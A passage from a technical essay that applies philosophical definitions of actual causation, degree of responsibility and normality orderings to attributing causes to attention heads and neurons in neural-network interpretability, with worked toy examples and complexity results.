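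The modified definition has no sufficiency clause, and because it allows components to be frozen, it admits another kind of cause in deeper networks. Lee and Bareinboim describe a switch that sends current through one of two circuits to the same light, which is on either way. If the unused circuit is frozen at "off", moving the switch turns the light off, so the switch counts as a cause of the light being on. A component that merely selects which of two equivalent heads supplies an answer would count for the same reason. Lee and Bareinboim's own definition rejects the switch because both circuits respond to it, so neither may be part of the contingency. In a network, when the candidate is in an early layer, that rule excludes most of the later layers from the contingency, since nearly everything downstream changes at least slightly. The other components in the candidate's layer can still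 be frozen, and those were all that E needed.

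## Limiting the size and membership of contingencies

Under ablation, the tiny head E becomes pivotal only if the experimenter first ablates another head. One way to restrict the definition is to give a lower score to causes that need more of these additional ablations, or to reject causes that need too many. Another is to exclude certain variables from the contingency, the set of variables that the experimenter changes first.

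### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from two elections, one won 11–0 and the other 6–5. Under the original definition, every vote for the winner is a cause in both, although each vote seems to matter more in the close race. They therefore give each cause a degree of responsibility,

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables that a contingency must move away from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. A but-for cause needs no changes and scores 1, as each winning vote does at 6–5. At 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

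The modified definition needs a different formula because its contingencies never change a value, which would make k zero every time. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a version that adds the number of variables in the cause to the number in the contingency. A component that is part of a cause X with contingency W then scores

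1/(|X| + |W|),

taking whichever cause and contingency make the score highest. At 11–0, six votes must change together to reverse the result, so each is again worth 1/6.

When ablation is the only permitted change, all five heads score 1/2 under every version of the definition, because none is a but-for cause and each belongs to a minimal set of two. If the candidate's contribution can instead take any value, all five score 1. Limiting the contingency's size doesn't distinguish the heads either. No head qualifies as a cause under ablation if the contingency must be empty, and all five qualify if it may contain one head.

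The tie arises because the formula measures redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance, where a score of 1/3 means that a system can survive two simultaneous failures. That works well for interchangeable parts, but here the formula gives heads A and E equal credit even though A contributes forty times as much.

An example from Halpern has the same feature. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill them, the companies are jointly a cause and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it took 80, the larger polluter is a but-for cause and has degree 1. Under the older definitions, the smaller polluter then has degree 1/2 if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, and 0 if the larger one's only alternative was to dump nothing. Halpern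 questions whether the verdict should depend on the larger polluter's alternatives. He suggests using the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible.

Scores don't separate large contributions from small ones much better in larger networks. In the earlier example of 50 companions, with contributions spread between 0 and 1, the experimenter had to remove components contributing a total of 12.5. This takes at least 15 components, so those with the largest contributions score 1/15. By a rough count, about two thousand groups of 16 companions fall just short of 12.5, by little enough that also removing the candidate, which contributes 0.001, makes up the difference. The candidate therefore scores at least 1/17, almost as much as a component with nearly a thousand times its effect.

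A cap of 14 on the size of the contingency would probably separate the two in this case. But the same cap would admit both if removing 11 were enough to change the output, and exclude both if removing 14 were necessary, so no fixed cap can work across prompts with different margins.

Changing the formula doesn't break the ties either. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions that 1/2ᵏ sometimes fits intuition better, but two components with the same k still get the same score. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with minimal sets {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All three players score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both sets. Breaking that tie requires counting the sets that contain each player, which a later section covers.

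### Splitting components and freezing them

The degree of responsibility also depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. Suppose head A consists of four neurons that contribute 1 each, and the researcher treats each neuron as a variable. The computation is the same, but some of the scores change. B and C still score 1/2, because ablating both removes 5. Each of A's neurons scores only 1/3, because no pair that includes one of them removes 4.05. C therefore scores higher than any of them, even though A as a whole contributes twice as much as C. D and E also fall to 1/3, although their contributions haven't changed.

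Scoring the head as a whole doesn't solve this, because the ranking of heads A and B then depends on which one the researcher splits into neurons. Triantafyllou and colleagues study agents who each take several actions, and they give an agent with m actions in a cause m times the single-action score. If the researcher splits A into four neurons, those neurons and E form a minimal set of five, and A scores 4/5. But if the researcher splits B into three neurons and leaves A whole, B scores 3/4 and A only 1/2.

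Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) faced the same problem with pixels in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Their tool divides an image into four regions, masks combinations of regions to find each one's degree of responsibility, and then subdivides the regions that matter. When the object is in the middle of the picture, all four quadrants can matter equally, so the first division reveals nothing. Because different divisions can produce different scores, they average over several random ones. They also assume that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible regions, which they found to hold because images are continuous. The neurons in a layer have no such spatial arrangement, so a similar search could discard an important neuron along with an unimportant group.

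Definitions also differ on whether frozen variables count towards the size of a contingency. To show that the trainee's shot is a cause, it is enough to freeze the supervisor at "does not shoot". Chockler and Halpern count only changed values, so the shot scores 1. The formula for the modified definition also counts the frozen variable, so the shot scores 1/2. Strobel, Azeem and Leue count frozen variables too, in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. In the parallel case of the two rock-throwers, Chockler and Halpern also get 1/2 if they rule out the state in which an accurately thrown rock misses an intact bottle.

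Counting frozen variables toward a contingency's size could change scores substantially in a language model. Suppose that ablating three primary heads changes the answer only while eight backup heads stay frozen, and that no smaller combination does so. Each primary head then scores 1/3 if frozen heads don't count and 1/11 if they do. Neither convention is satisfactory. If frozen variables don't count, a size limit doesn't restrict the modified definition at all, because its contingencies consist entirely of frozen variables. If they do count, holding an MLP block fixed adds one to the size when the researcher treats the block as one variable and thousands when every neuron is a variable.

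### Restricting which variables may take part

Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2019), in *Causality & Control Flow*, argue that a contingency should contain only certain kinds of variable. They borrow from programming the distinction between control-flow variables, which record which steps of a program ran, and data variables, which hold the values that those steps read and wrote. In the examples from Halpern's 2015 paper, they found that nearly all the useful contingencies froze control-flow variables, such as whether the second rock hit the bottle. In the exceptions, Halpern thought the verdict was wrong.

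Their own example shows how freezing data in a contingency can add a cause. A couple have agreed to attend a concert but can't remember whether it is Bach or Stravinsky. A note in their shared calendar says Bach, so both choose Bach and they take the train together. If the note had said Stravinsky, they would both have chosen Stravinsky and still taken the train together. But if we freeze one partner's choice at "Bach" and change the note to "Stravinsky", they disagree and neither takes the train. The modified definition therefore counts the note's saying "Bach" as a cause of the shared journey. Künnemann and colleagues propose allowing only data variables as causes and only control-flow variables, at their actual values, as contingencies. The partner's choice is data, so it can't be frozen in a contingency, and the note is no longer a cause.

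Künnemann and colleagues think that even this is too loose. In one of their examples, an assassin adds poison only if a bodyguard has already added the antidote. If we freeze "the assassin added poison" and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, which most people reject. They prefer to define causes by sufficiency, finding a smallest set of data values that guarantees the outcome while every step that didn't run stays switched off. They report satisfactory answers on all 34 examples they collected from the literature, but they don't claim that control flow can be defined wherever causation applies.

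Control flow is hard to define in a standard transformer. Its forward pass runs the same operations in the same order for every prompt, so on a literal reading it has no control-flow variables and every contingency is empty. An experimenter could then no longer freeze the backup heads to show what the primary heads did, and would have to ablate both groups together, which makes the backups part of the cause. Mixture-of-experts models do have branches, because a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. One could also treat whether each ReLU neuron is active as control flow. But Künnemann and colleagues require a step to be off whenever all the steps leading to it are off, and a ReLU neuron with a positive bias can be active when no neuron feeding it is.

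Triantafyllou and colleagues sort variables by a different test, designed for agents who act in sequence and see only part of the situation. In their example, an assassin poisons the victim's water whenever it is not already poisoned. He poisons it at his first opportunity, does nothing at his second, and the victim dies. If only the first act had been prevented, he would have poisoned the water at the second opportunity, and the victim would still have died. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore, strangely, the poisoning at the first opportunity together with the inaction at the second.

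They split such a but-for set in two. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information when taking it in the altered scenario, and to the contingency otherwise. The assassin would have found unpoisoned water at his second opportunity, so his inaction goes into the contingency and the poisoning alone is the cause. Because the cause and the contingency together make up a but-for set, they must also be minimal together. Lee and Bareinboim later imposed the same condition.

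Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated Goofspiel, a card game, to test how often this matters. In games with 12 actions, most runs had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, and at least four of those causes failed the joint minimality condition. When they corrected for both conditions, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

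In a transformer, what a component reads from the residual stream corresponds to an agent's information. Ablating a primary head changes what a later backup head reads, so the backup goes into the contingency and the primary head remains a cause, which seems right. But if a second primary head is in a later layer than the first, its input changes too, and it also stops being a cause. Applied strictly, the rule favours early components simply because they are early, and relaxing it requires deciding how large a change in input is too large.

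Neither restriction excludes E. The five heads are in the same layer, so altering one doesn't change another's input, and all six minimal sets pass the information test. Banning contingencies doesn't exclude these sets either, because the modified definition only requires changing A and E together, without freezing anything. To exclude E, a rule would have to restrict which components can join it in the *cause*, or which values they can take there.

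### How hard it is to find the causes

A definition of actual cause is of little use if nobody can compute its answers, even if they are right. Computer scientists classify problems by how their difficulty grows with the number of variables. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the complete problems in a class are the hardest in it. Σ₂ᴾ is a level above NP and covers problems where even checking a proposed solution means ruling out an exponential number of possible counterexamples. Solving a problem in D₁ᴾ means showing that one NP problem has a solution and that another has none. D₂ᴾ is defined the same way, with Σ₂ᴾ problems in place of NP problems.

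| Definition | Is this set of variables a cause? | Is this one variable a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

The two entries for the original definition are the same because its causes are always single variables. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that result, and also that the problem becomes NP-complete if every variable has only two values. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues determined the complexity of the updated definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). Its complexity does not fall in the same way when variables have only two values. Halpern determined the complexity of the modified definition.

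The sufficiency clause accounts for the extra level. Under the modified definition, one run of the model is enough to check a proposed contingency and new values for the candidate. The older versions also require showing that the outcome returns for every subset of variables reset to their actual values. For causes with several variables, minimality requires a proof that no smaller set would do.

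Halpern's proof of hardness shows that choosing which variables to freeze makes the problem hard even without that clause. Take a logical formula over X₁, …, Xₙ, and let every Xᵢ copy a variable X₀, whose actual value is 0. Let Y be 1 if X₀ = 1 and the formula is true, and 0 otherwise. Setting X₀ to 1 sets every copy to 1 except those frozen at 0, so choosing which copies to freeze assigns true or false to each variable in the formula. X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

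These are worst-case results, and limiting the size of contingencies makes the search more practical. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which form about 178 million triples. At a thousand forward passes a second, ablating each triple on one prompt would take about two days. A million neurons form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take about 16 years at the same speed. These figures assume that each component has only one alternative value and that no components are frozen. Each remaining component that may be frozen doubles the number of tests.

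Small limits also miss real cases. In Yavuz's experiment, the smallest group of neurons that reversed the answer had up to eight members. Raising the limit to eight would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ groups of that size among 1,024 components.

### Exact and approximate search

Strobel and colleagues' method finds every minimal cause under the modified definition without testing each combination separately. Their variables are the yes-or-no input features of a neural network, and a separate causal model describes how those features depend on one another. In their running example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5 for "high risk". Setting "high expenses" to false, and letting the change affect the other features, lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Setting "negative cashflow" to false doesn't change the classification by itself, because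 for this applicant it also makes "unsecured exposure" true. If unsecured exposure is held at false, the classification changes, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

The method tests candidate sets from smallest to largest and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, which guarantees minimality. For each candidate, it uses branch and bound to search the possible contingencies, each of which specifies which other features stay frozen and which respond naturally. The algorithm starts with these choices undecided and calculates the lowest and highest scores the network could produce under any of them. If the lowest score is above the threshold, no contingency works and the algorithm discards them all at once. If the highest is below the threshold, every contingency works. Otherwise, the algorithm picks one undecided feature and repeats the calculation for each of its two options.

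On randomly generated causal models, with a time limit of 180 seconds, the method finished every run with up to 28 features. A third of the runs failed at 30 features, and all of them failed at 34. Brute force stopped working beyond 20 features. Enlarging the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons barely changed the running time, because the neurons were not candidates. If they had been, each neuron would have multiplied the number of combinations by up to three, as each feature does.

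The complete lists of causes were often long. Of 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. Nearly a third had at least 15. Limiting the size of causes excludes the larger ones but makes the search easier to finish. A limit of eight features per cause would have kept only 59.4% of the causes, but it let the method finish almost every run with up to 38 features.

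Strobel and colleagues' case study used records from the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. A network used 20 features, ten of which follow logically from the other ten, to flag households whose benefits might have been decided wrongly. The flagged households in the test data had 11 distinct profiles. The median profile had 23 minimal causes when the dependencies between features were kept, and 50 when the features were treated as independent. Of the 1,118 causes found this second way, 14.9% were spurious, meaning that the flag remained once the dependent features were allowed to respond. Another 14.8% exactly matched a cause from the model with dependencies.

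The network was only slightly better than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% accuracy against 60.3%), and the authors caution that the spurious share is specific to this model. The comparison is still relevant to ablation, which also sets an internal value without regard to what would normally produce it. Even respecting the dependencies left long explanations, with a median of 23 causes for one decision about 20 features, which is more than most people could use.

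Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, propose a faster search that may miss some causes. Their basic algorithm is a beam search, which starts with small changes, keeps a fixed number of the most promising ones, and repeatedly extends those by another variable. It requires a test of whether the outcome still holds and a heuristic that estimates how close the outcome is to failing. A wider beam finds more causes but takes longer, though the time grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Unlike earlier exact methods, the algorithm also handles variables with more than two values and models with random elements. When the causal graph is known, a second algorithm divides the search into smaller problems, and they prove that this division itself loses no causes.

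Strobel and colleagues point out that beam search may return an incomplete list of causes, or causes with unnecessary members. In their tests, it was the fastest method with up to ten features, but it timed out on most runs with 14 and finished only one of the 11 household profiles. Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that someone must design the heuristic for each new kind of problem. For a language model, an obvious candidate is the margin between the correct token and its competitor.

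A beam search guided by the margin that keeps one combination at a time would ablate A first, because that brings the five-head total closest to the threshold. It would then find the four pairs that contain A, including A with E, and miss the two minimal sets that don't. Keeping two combinations at a time would find all six. Among 50 components, a narrow beam would mostly find sets of the largest contributors and would probably never reach the component that contributes 0.001. That list might be more useful to a researcher than the complete one, but the tiny component would be missing only because the search stopped early, and a wider beam could find it.

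## Ranking contingencies by how normal they are

A cap on the size of a contingency limits how many components can be altered, but not how strange their new values can be. A normality ordering ranks the altered states by how normal they are. The idea came from pairs of cases that have the same equations but that people judge differently.

One such pair is the needless antidote and the forest fire. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote was enough for survival, and either the lightning or the match was enough for the fire, so the two models differ only in their labels. Yet most people accept the match as a cause of the fire and deny that the antidote caused the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. A definition based only on the equations must treat both cases the same way, so rewording AC2 can't separate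 them unless the new wording uses information beyond the equations.

### Adding an ordering to the model

Halpern and Hitchcock define a world as an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, whether or not it obeys the equations. They add a relation ⪰ on worlds, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. An extended causal model is the triple (S, F, ⪰), in which S lists the variables with their possible values and F contains the equations. The relation is a partial preorder, which means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and that if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Two worlds can also be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

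The ordering enters the definition through one extra clause in AC2(a). If s is the actual world and s′ is the witness, the witness counts only if

s′ ⪰ s.

The clause formalizes an observation by the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who found that when people imagine an event undone, they more readily change something exceptional than something routine. Unlike the modified definition or a size limit, the clause restricts the value given to the candidate as well as the values in the contingency, because it applies to the complete witness. The tiny head E was a but-for cause when its contribution was allowed to drop from 0.1 to −3.95, and an ordering can reject that witness as abnormal. Halpern and Pass make the set of permitted witnesses a parameter of their definition, and a normality threshold is one way to specify that set.

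People usually know what is typical for single variables but not for whole worlds, so *Graded Causation and Defaults* offers a rule of thumb. A world s is more normal than a world s′ if some variables take more typical values in s and none takes a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

In the fire case, lightning and dropped matches are both atypical, so the witness with neither is more normal than the actual world, and both events still count as causes. In the coffee case, poison and antidote are both atypical. The actual world has only the antidote and the witness has only the poison, so the two are incomparable and the witness is ruled out. The antidote is therefore no longer a cause. The assassin's restraint isn't one either, which Halpern and Hitchcock don't find especially counterintuitive.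 Halpern's earlier version, from 2008, ranked every pair of worlds, so one of these two would have had to rank as more normal than the other.

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) stops the antidote from counting as a cause in another way, by adding a variable for whether any poison was neutralized. None was, and resetting that variable to its actual value shows that the antidote had no effect. Halpern thinks this is arguably better than ranking contingencies by normality. Blanchard and Schaffer argue that definitions of causation don't need normality at all. Halpern disagrees, partly because nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace it.

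He also shows that adding variables to a model can change what counts as a cause. If two independent variables both equal 1, neither causes the other. But suppose we add a third variable that is normally 1, and the second variable becomes 0 only if the first and third are both 0. Every experiment on the original pair still gives the same result, but the first variable being 1 now counts as a cause of the second being 1. Adding another variable can make it a non-cause again, adding one more can make it a cause again, and this can continue forever. Each time it becomes a cause again, it does so because a new variable can take an abnormal value. Under suitable assumptions about normality, adding a variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can reverse the change. This is useful for networks, because examining them more closely nearly always reveals more variables.

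The ordering can also rank causes, in addition to accepting or rejecting witnesses. A witness is a best witness for a cause if no other witness for that cause is more normal. Causes with more normal best witnesses rank higher, and Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call them causes. In the 2014 paper, Halpern uses this ranking without the threshold, so a cause whose best witnesses are abnormal ranks low instead of being excluded.

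### Flowers and pens

Philosophers disagree about omissions even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose a homeowner is away in hot weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them, so the heat and the omission are both but-for causes. The witness for the heat is a cool spell with no watering, and the witness for the omission is hot weather with watering. Halpern and Hitchcock trace four positions in the literature to different rankings of how normal the second witness is.

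| Position on omissions | Normality of "hot and watered" | Verdict on the neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Below the actual world | Not a cause |
| Causes of a secondary kind | At least equal to the actual world, but well below "cool and unwatered" | A cause, though the heat is a much better one |
| Always causes | Close or equal to "cool and unwatered" | About as good a cause as the heat |
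| Causes if someone had a duty to act | At least equal to the actual world only if the neighbour was supposed to water | A cause only in that case |

In the third row, everyone else in the street also becomes a cause, because they failed to water the flowers too. The same problem arises with inactive neurons that could have changed the output by firing. An ordering by normality can separate a neuron that usually fires on such prompts from one that never does, much as the last row separates the neighbour who promised to help from a stranger.

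Experiments suggest that people judge causes this way. In a story that Knobe and Fraser gave to participants in 2008, a philosophy department lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but tells faculty to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, none are left, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. If either had not taken a pen, there would have been no problem, so the two actions play the same role in the equations. Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The claim that Professor Smith caused the problem averaged 2.2, and the claim that the assistant did averaged −1.2. On the graded account, a world where the professor leaves the pen is more normal than one where the assistant does, so the professor's action has the better witness.

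Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference. The professor scored 4.05, barely above the midpoint, and the assistant scored 2.51. When the researchers changed the story so that faculty were allowed to take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant's action was the same. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that people judge causation at least partly by comparison.

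They find the same pattern in the law. Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob's cigarette sets it alight. Anne's negligence ranks above Bob's act if he was careless, but below it if he threw the cigarette maliciously. An event's rank can therefore depend on how abnormal the other events were, so an attention head could rise or fall in the ranking because of what is typical for a different head.

### Several kinds of norm in one ordering

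"Normal" can mean statistically common, morally or legally proper, or working as designed, as a healthy heart does. Halpern and Hitchcock let all of these meanings shape one ordering. They argue that people move easily between the meanings and often use one as a stand-in for another. For example, few people have statistics on how often professors take pens, but many know what professors ought to do and reason from that. This substitution can lead to mistakes, as when schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands because they treated what most people did as what everyone should do.

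The 2015 paper *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* points out that Halpern and Hitchcock's formal ranking merges statistical and normative judgments, although they still separate the two informally when they discuss examples. *Two types of typicality* challenges the lesson of the pen experiment. It holds that people who say an agent caused something typically mean that the agent was responsible for it. If so, the ratings show whom people blame and are weak support for ranking attention heads by normality. Halpern and Hitchcock cite contrary evidence from Hitchcock and Knobe, who found the same effect for norms of proper functioning, which can apply even when there is no one to blame.

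Relying on norms may also make causation subjective, since people disagree about what is normal. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, mentions the "incredulous stares" that this provokes. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is partly subjective but deny that this is a defect. They say the causal structure is objective, because once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is a correct set of equations, which experiments can test. Actual causation has a narrower purpose, which is to assign responsibility after the event. If people use it to find a good place to intervene next time, as Hitchcock and Knobe suggest, it makes sense for norms to influence the answer. Some orderings of normality are also better than others. A lawyer who calls an act abnormal, for example, has to give the court reasons.

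Huber would rather derive the equations from the normality ranking than keep the two separate. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, reply with a version of the pen story in which a department chair forbids faculty to take pens and Professor Smith ignores the rule. The model has to represent both that Smith would take a pen despite the rule and that doing so is abnormal, which a single ordering can't do.

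Their defence only partly applies to networks. The trained weights supply the objective structure, but nobody set a policy for individual heads, and training rewards good outputs without specifying how a given head should behave. That leaves mainly statistical norms, which depend on the inputs used to collect the statistics. Two researchers could agree on the result of every ablation and still disagree about the causes because one collected statistics on news articles and the other on computer code.

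### The five heads again

Suppose a researcher runs the network with heads A to E on many inputs and records how often each combination of heads is silent. The frequencies below are invented. Ablation is again the only permitted change, so under the modified definition the only witnesses are the six states in which exactly one minimal set is silent.

| Silent heads | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| None (the actual state) | 60% |
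| A, D | 5% |
| B, C | 4% |
| A, C | 1% |
| A, B | 0.1% |
| A, E | 0.01% |
| B, D, E | 0.01% |

If more frequent states are more normal, no witness is nearly as normal as the actual state. The threshold therefore excludes all six, and the "yes" has no causes. Halpern noticed the same result for a gardener who waters her plants as usual. The plants survive, but a world in which she neglects them is less normal, so her watering doesn't count as a cause of their survival. Rosenberg and Glymour include this among their objections to the threshold. It is a serious one here, because researchers often want to explain how a network produces an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt.

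The threshold would work well if the actual state were rarer, at 2%. It would then accept A with D and B with C and reject the other four sets, which would exclude E and keep everything else. At 0.005%, however, it would accept all six sets and include E again. The threshold depends on how rare the actual state is, which is unrelated to how much E contributes.

The graded version is more useful than the degree of responsibility, which gave all five heads a score of 1/2. It ranks A and D first, because their best witness occurs on 5% of inputs, followed by B and C at 4%. E comes last because its best witness occurs on 0.01% of inputs, making it 500 times rarer than the best witness for A and D.

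The order among the top-ranked heads is less reliable. According to Rosenberg and Glymour, when Halpern treats normality as probability, he takes "more normal" to mean "much more probable", and 5% and 4% are too close to rank on that reading. D also ties with A for first place and ranks above B, although A contributes four times as much as D and B contributes three times as much. This happens because A and D are often silent together. If the frequencies for "A, D" and "A, E" were swapped, E would tie with A for first place and D would come last, even though each head would contribute the same as before.

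In a larger network, a tiny component's grade might be closer to the others' grades, because it depends only on the component's best witness and there may be billions of witnesses. The component that contributes 0.001 alongside 50 larger ones probably belongs to a minimal set of 17 components, at most two more than the smallest set has. Suppose that each component is silent on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others. Each extra silent component then makes a state nine times rarer, so the tiny component's best witness is at most 81 times rarer than the best one for any component.

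Finding the best witness is also harder than finding any witness, because a witness that the search misses could change the ranking. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that provably finds every actual cause in an acyclic model by working backwards from the states in which the outcome fails. The graded version needs a complete list, but for a network with 200 billion minimal sets around a single component, just writing that list down would be a large job.

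### Frozen components and broken equations

The five heads don't affect one another. When components do, an ordering can rule out the witnesses that reveal the main cause. In the modified definition's witness for the trainee's shot, the trainee doesn't shoot and the supervisor, though ready, does nothing, which breaks the equation for the supervisor's behaviour. This world is more typical than the actual one because the trainee doesn't shoot, but less typical because the supervisor fails to respond. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the threshold excludes the witness. The remaining option is to change the trainee's shot and the supervisor's readiness together, which makes the supervisor's readiness part of the cause.

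Rosenberg and Glymour use the example of the two rock-throwers to make this objection. Halpern first concedes that the result seems inappropriate, then replies that the witness "does not seem so abnormal". They accuse him of choosing the normality ordering to get the verdict he wants. The updated definition avoids the problem because it allows a witness in which the supervisor was never ready, and this witness is consistent with every equation.

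Halpern and Hitchcock do allow for judgments about how one variable typically depends on another. In one of their examples, two bodyguards stage a fake rescue in which one adds an antidote and the other adds poison only once the antidote is in. The equations match those of a poisoner with a backup, but most people deny that the antidote saved the victim. The witness for counting the antidote as a cause has poison going in without any antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock reject this witness because they rank that arrangement as the least typical, since it would require a guard who wants to kill. In the backup case, they accept a witness that breaks the corresponding equation because it is normal for people not to poison one another.

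Attention heads have no intentions that we could use to judge what is normal for them. If we freeze GPT-2's backup heads while removing the primary ones, the backups don't respond as they normally would. A strict ordering would rank that state low, even though it is the one that shows what the primary heads were doing.

### An ordering for a million components

An unrestricted ordering of a network's possible states is far too large to write down. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the problem with a doctor who considers five yes-or-no variables, such as stress and headaches. The variables have 32 possible combinations of values, or worlds, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rank these in strict order. Storing the equations and one ordering takes nearly 200 bits. With fifty variables, it would take roughly 50 × 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 7,000 terabytes. A network with a million on-or-off components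 would have about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ states, and real activations take many more than two values.

Halpern conceded in 2008 that supplying a complete ranking may be infeasible when there are many variables. The compact representation instead uses a small table for each variable, listing how plausible each of its values is given the values of the variables that feed into it. Each world then has a list of plausibility values, one for every variable. One world is at least as normal as another if, for every plausibility value on the other's list, its own list has one at least as high.

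Two default rules shorten the tables. Under Normal Causality, a variable typically obeys its equation, and all violations are equally atypical. Under Minimality, plausibility values for different variables are incomparable unless specified otherwise. In the forest fire example, the ordering of all eight worlds then follows from the equation for the fire and the assumptions that lightning is less plausible than no lightning and a dropped match less plausible than none.

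The saving depends on each variable having few inputs. With n variables and at most k inputs each, the tables need about n × 2ᵏ entries. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads a stream that 132 earlier heads have written to, so even if each of those were only on or off, its table would have about 5 × 10³⁹ rows. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid such tables for equations by writing a formula, such as one stating that a candidate wins with at least six of eleven votes. A network's weights provide such formulas for all its equations, and Normal Causality then derives part of the ordering from them without further specification.

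That part can't rank the causes. Normal Causality covers only variables with no exogenous inputs, so suppose the researcher treats the initial encoding of the prompt as an endogenous variable and the rule covers every head. The actual state obeys all the equations, but an ablated head violates its own, because its equation gives it some activity and it produces none. Every witness is therefore less normal than the actual state, and nothing counts as a cause under the threshold on any prompt. The graded version can't rank the causes either. Minimality allows a comparison only when one witness's set of violations contains the other's, so silencing A and D is incomparable with silencing B and C. By definition, no minimal set contains another, so all six witnesses are incomparable.

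The useful information would have to come from outside the default rules. Separate typicality scores for each component can't record which components tend to go silent together, though they are easy to store. In the invented figures, A is silent together with D 50 times as often as with B, and with C ten times as often as with B. If heads went silent independently, D would have to be 50 times as likely to be silent as B, and C ten times as likely. Combined with the 4% for B and C, this would require D to be silent on about 245% of inputs, which is impossible.

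The ordering therefore has to cover at least the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of components, and larger minimal sets may require it to cover more than pairs. Halpern and Hitchcock designed their representation to be psychologically realistic. They picture a lawyer defending an ordering piece by piece, arguing that a lightning strike was hard to foresee and that lighting a fire broke a statute. Nobody could defend an ordering of a million neurons that way, so the tables would have to come from recorded activations.

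## Choosing a default value for a neuron or an attention head

Nobody can rank all the possible states of a million components, but giving each component one reference value, which philosophers call a default value, takes only a million numbers. Interpretability researchers already choose a default value whenever they ablate a component, so their choice of ablation partly determines which components can count as causes.

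### Default and deviant values

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) defines a variable's default value as the one we would expect without any information about intervening causes, and calls every other value deviant. Defaults are typically states that persist by themselves. For example, a living person stays alive unless something kills them, and in Newtonian physics an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. Defaults can depend on the level of analysis, since a physiologist who sees how much a body must do to stay alive might treat death as the default.

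Hall (2007) argues in *Structural equations and causation* that the usual structural-equations accounts fail because they leave out the distinction between default and deviant values. Hitchcock describes Peter Menzies's theory as perhaps the most similar to his own. More recently, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes the list of default and deviant values part of the causal model.

Hitchcock uses defaults to decide when the but-for test is reliable. To test whether X caused Y, we take the network of variables on the paths from X to Y and hold everything else at its actual value. The network is self-contained if each variable takes its default value whenever all its inputs from within the network do. In a self-contained network, X caused Y exactly when Y depends on X, with no contingency. Hitchcock calls dependence in any other network "parasitic" and doesn't say whether it is real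 causation. If Y doesn't depend on X in such a network, he falls back on a definition such as Halpern and Pearl's.

In the needless antidote example, let A be poison, B antidote and D death, with D = A ∧ ¬B and a default of 0 for each. Only the antidote went into the coffee, so A = 0, B = 1 and D = 0. If we set B to its default and leave A at 0, D is still 0, its own default, so the network from B to D is self-contained. We therefore check whether survival depends on the antidote without considering the contingency in which the assassin uses the poison. It doesn't, so the antidote didn't cause survival.

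Now suppose two people each put a lethal dose in the coffee, so that D = A ∨ B. If we set B to 0, the other dose still kills the victim, which is a deviant outcome. The network is therefore not self-contained, so the Halpern–Pearl definition applies and each dose counts as a cause.

The same reasoning removes an unwanted cause in a neural network. Suppose an attention head would suppress a wrong answer, but nothing is promoting that answer. If we treat the answer's absence as the default outcome, the head's activity did not cause its absence.

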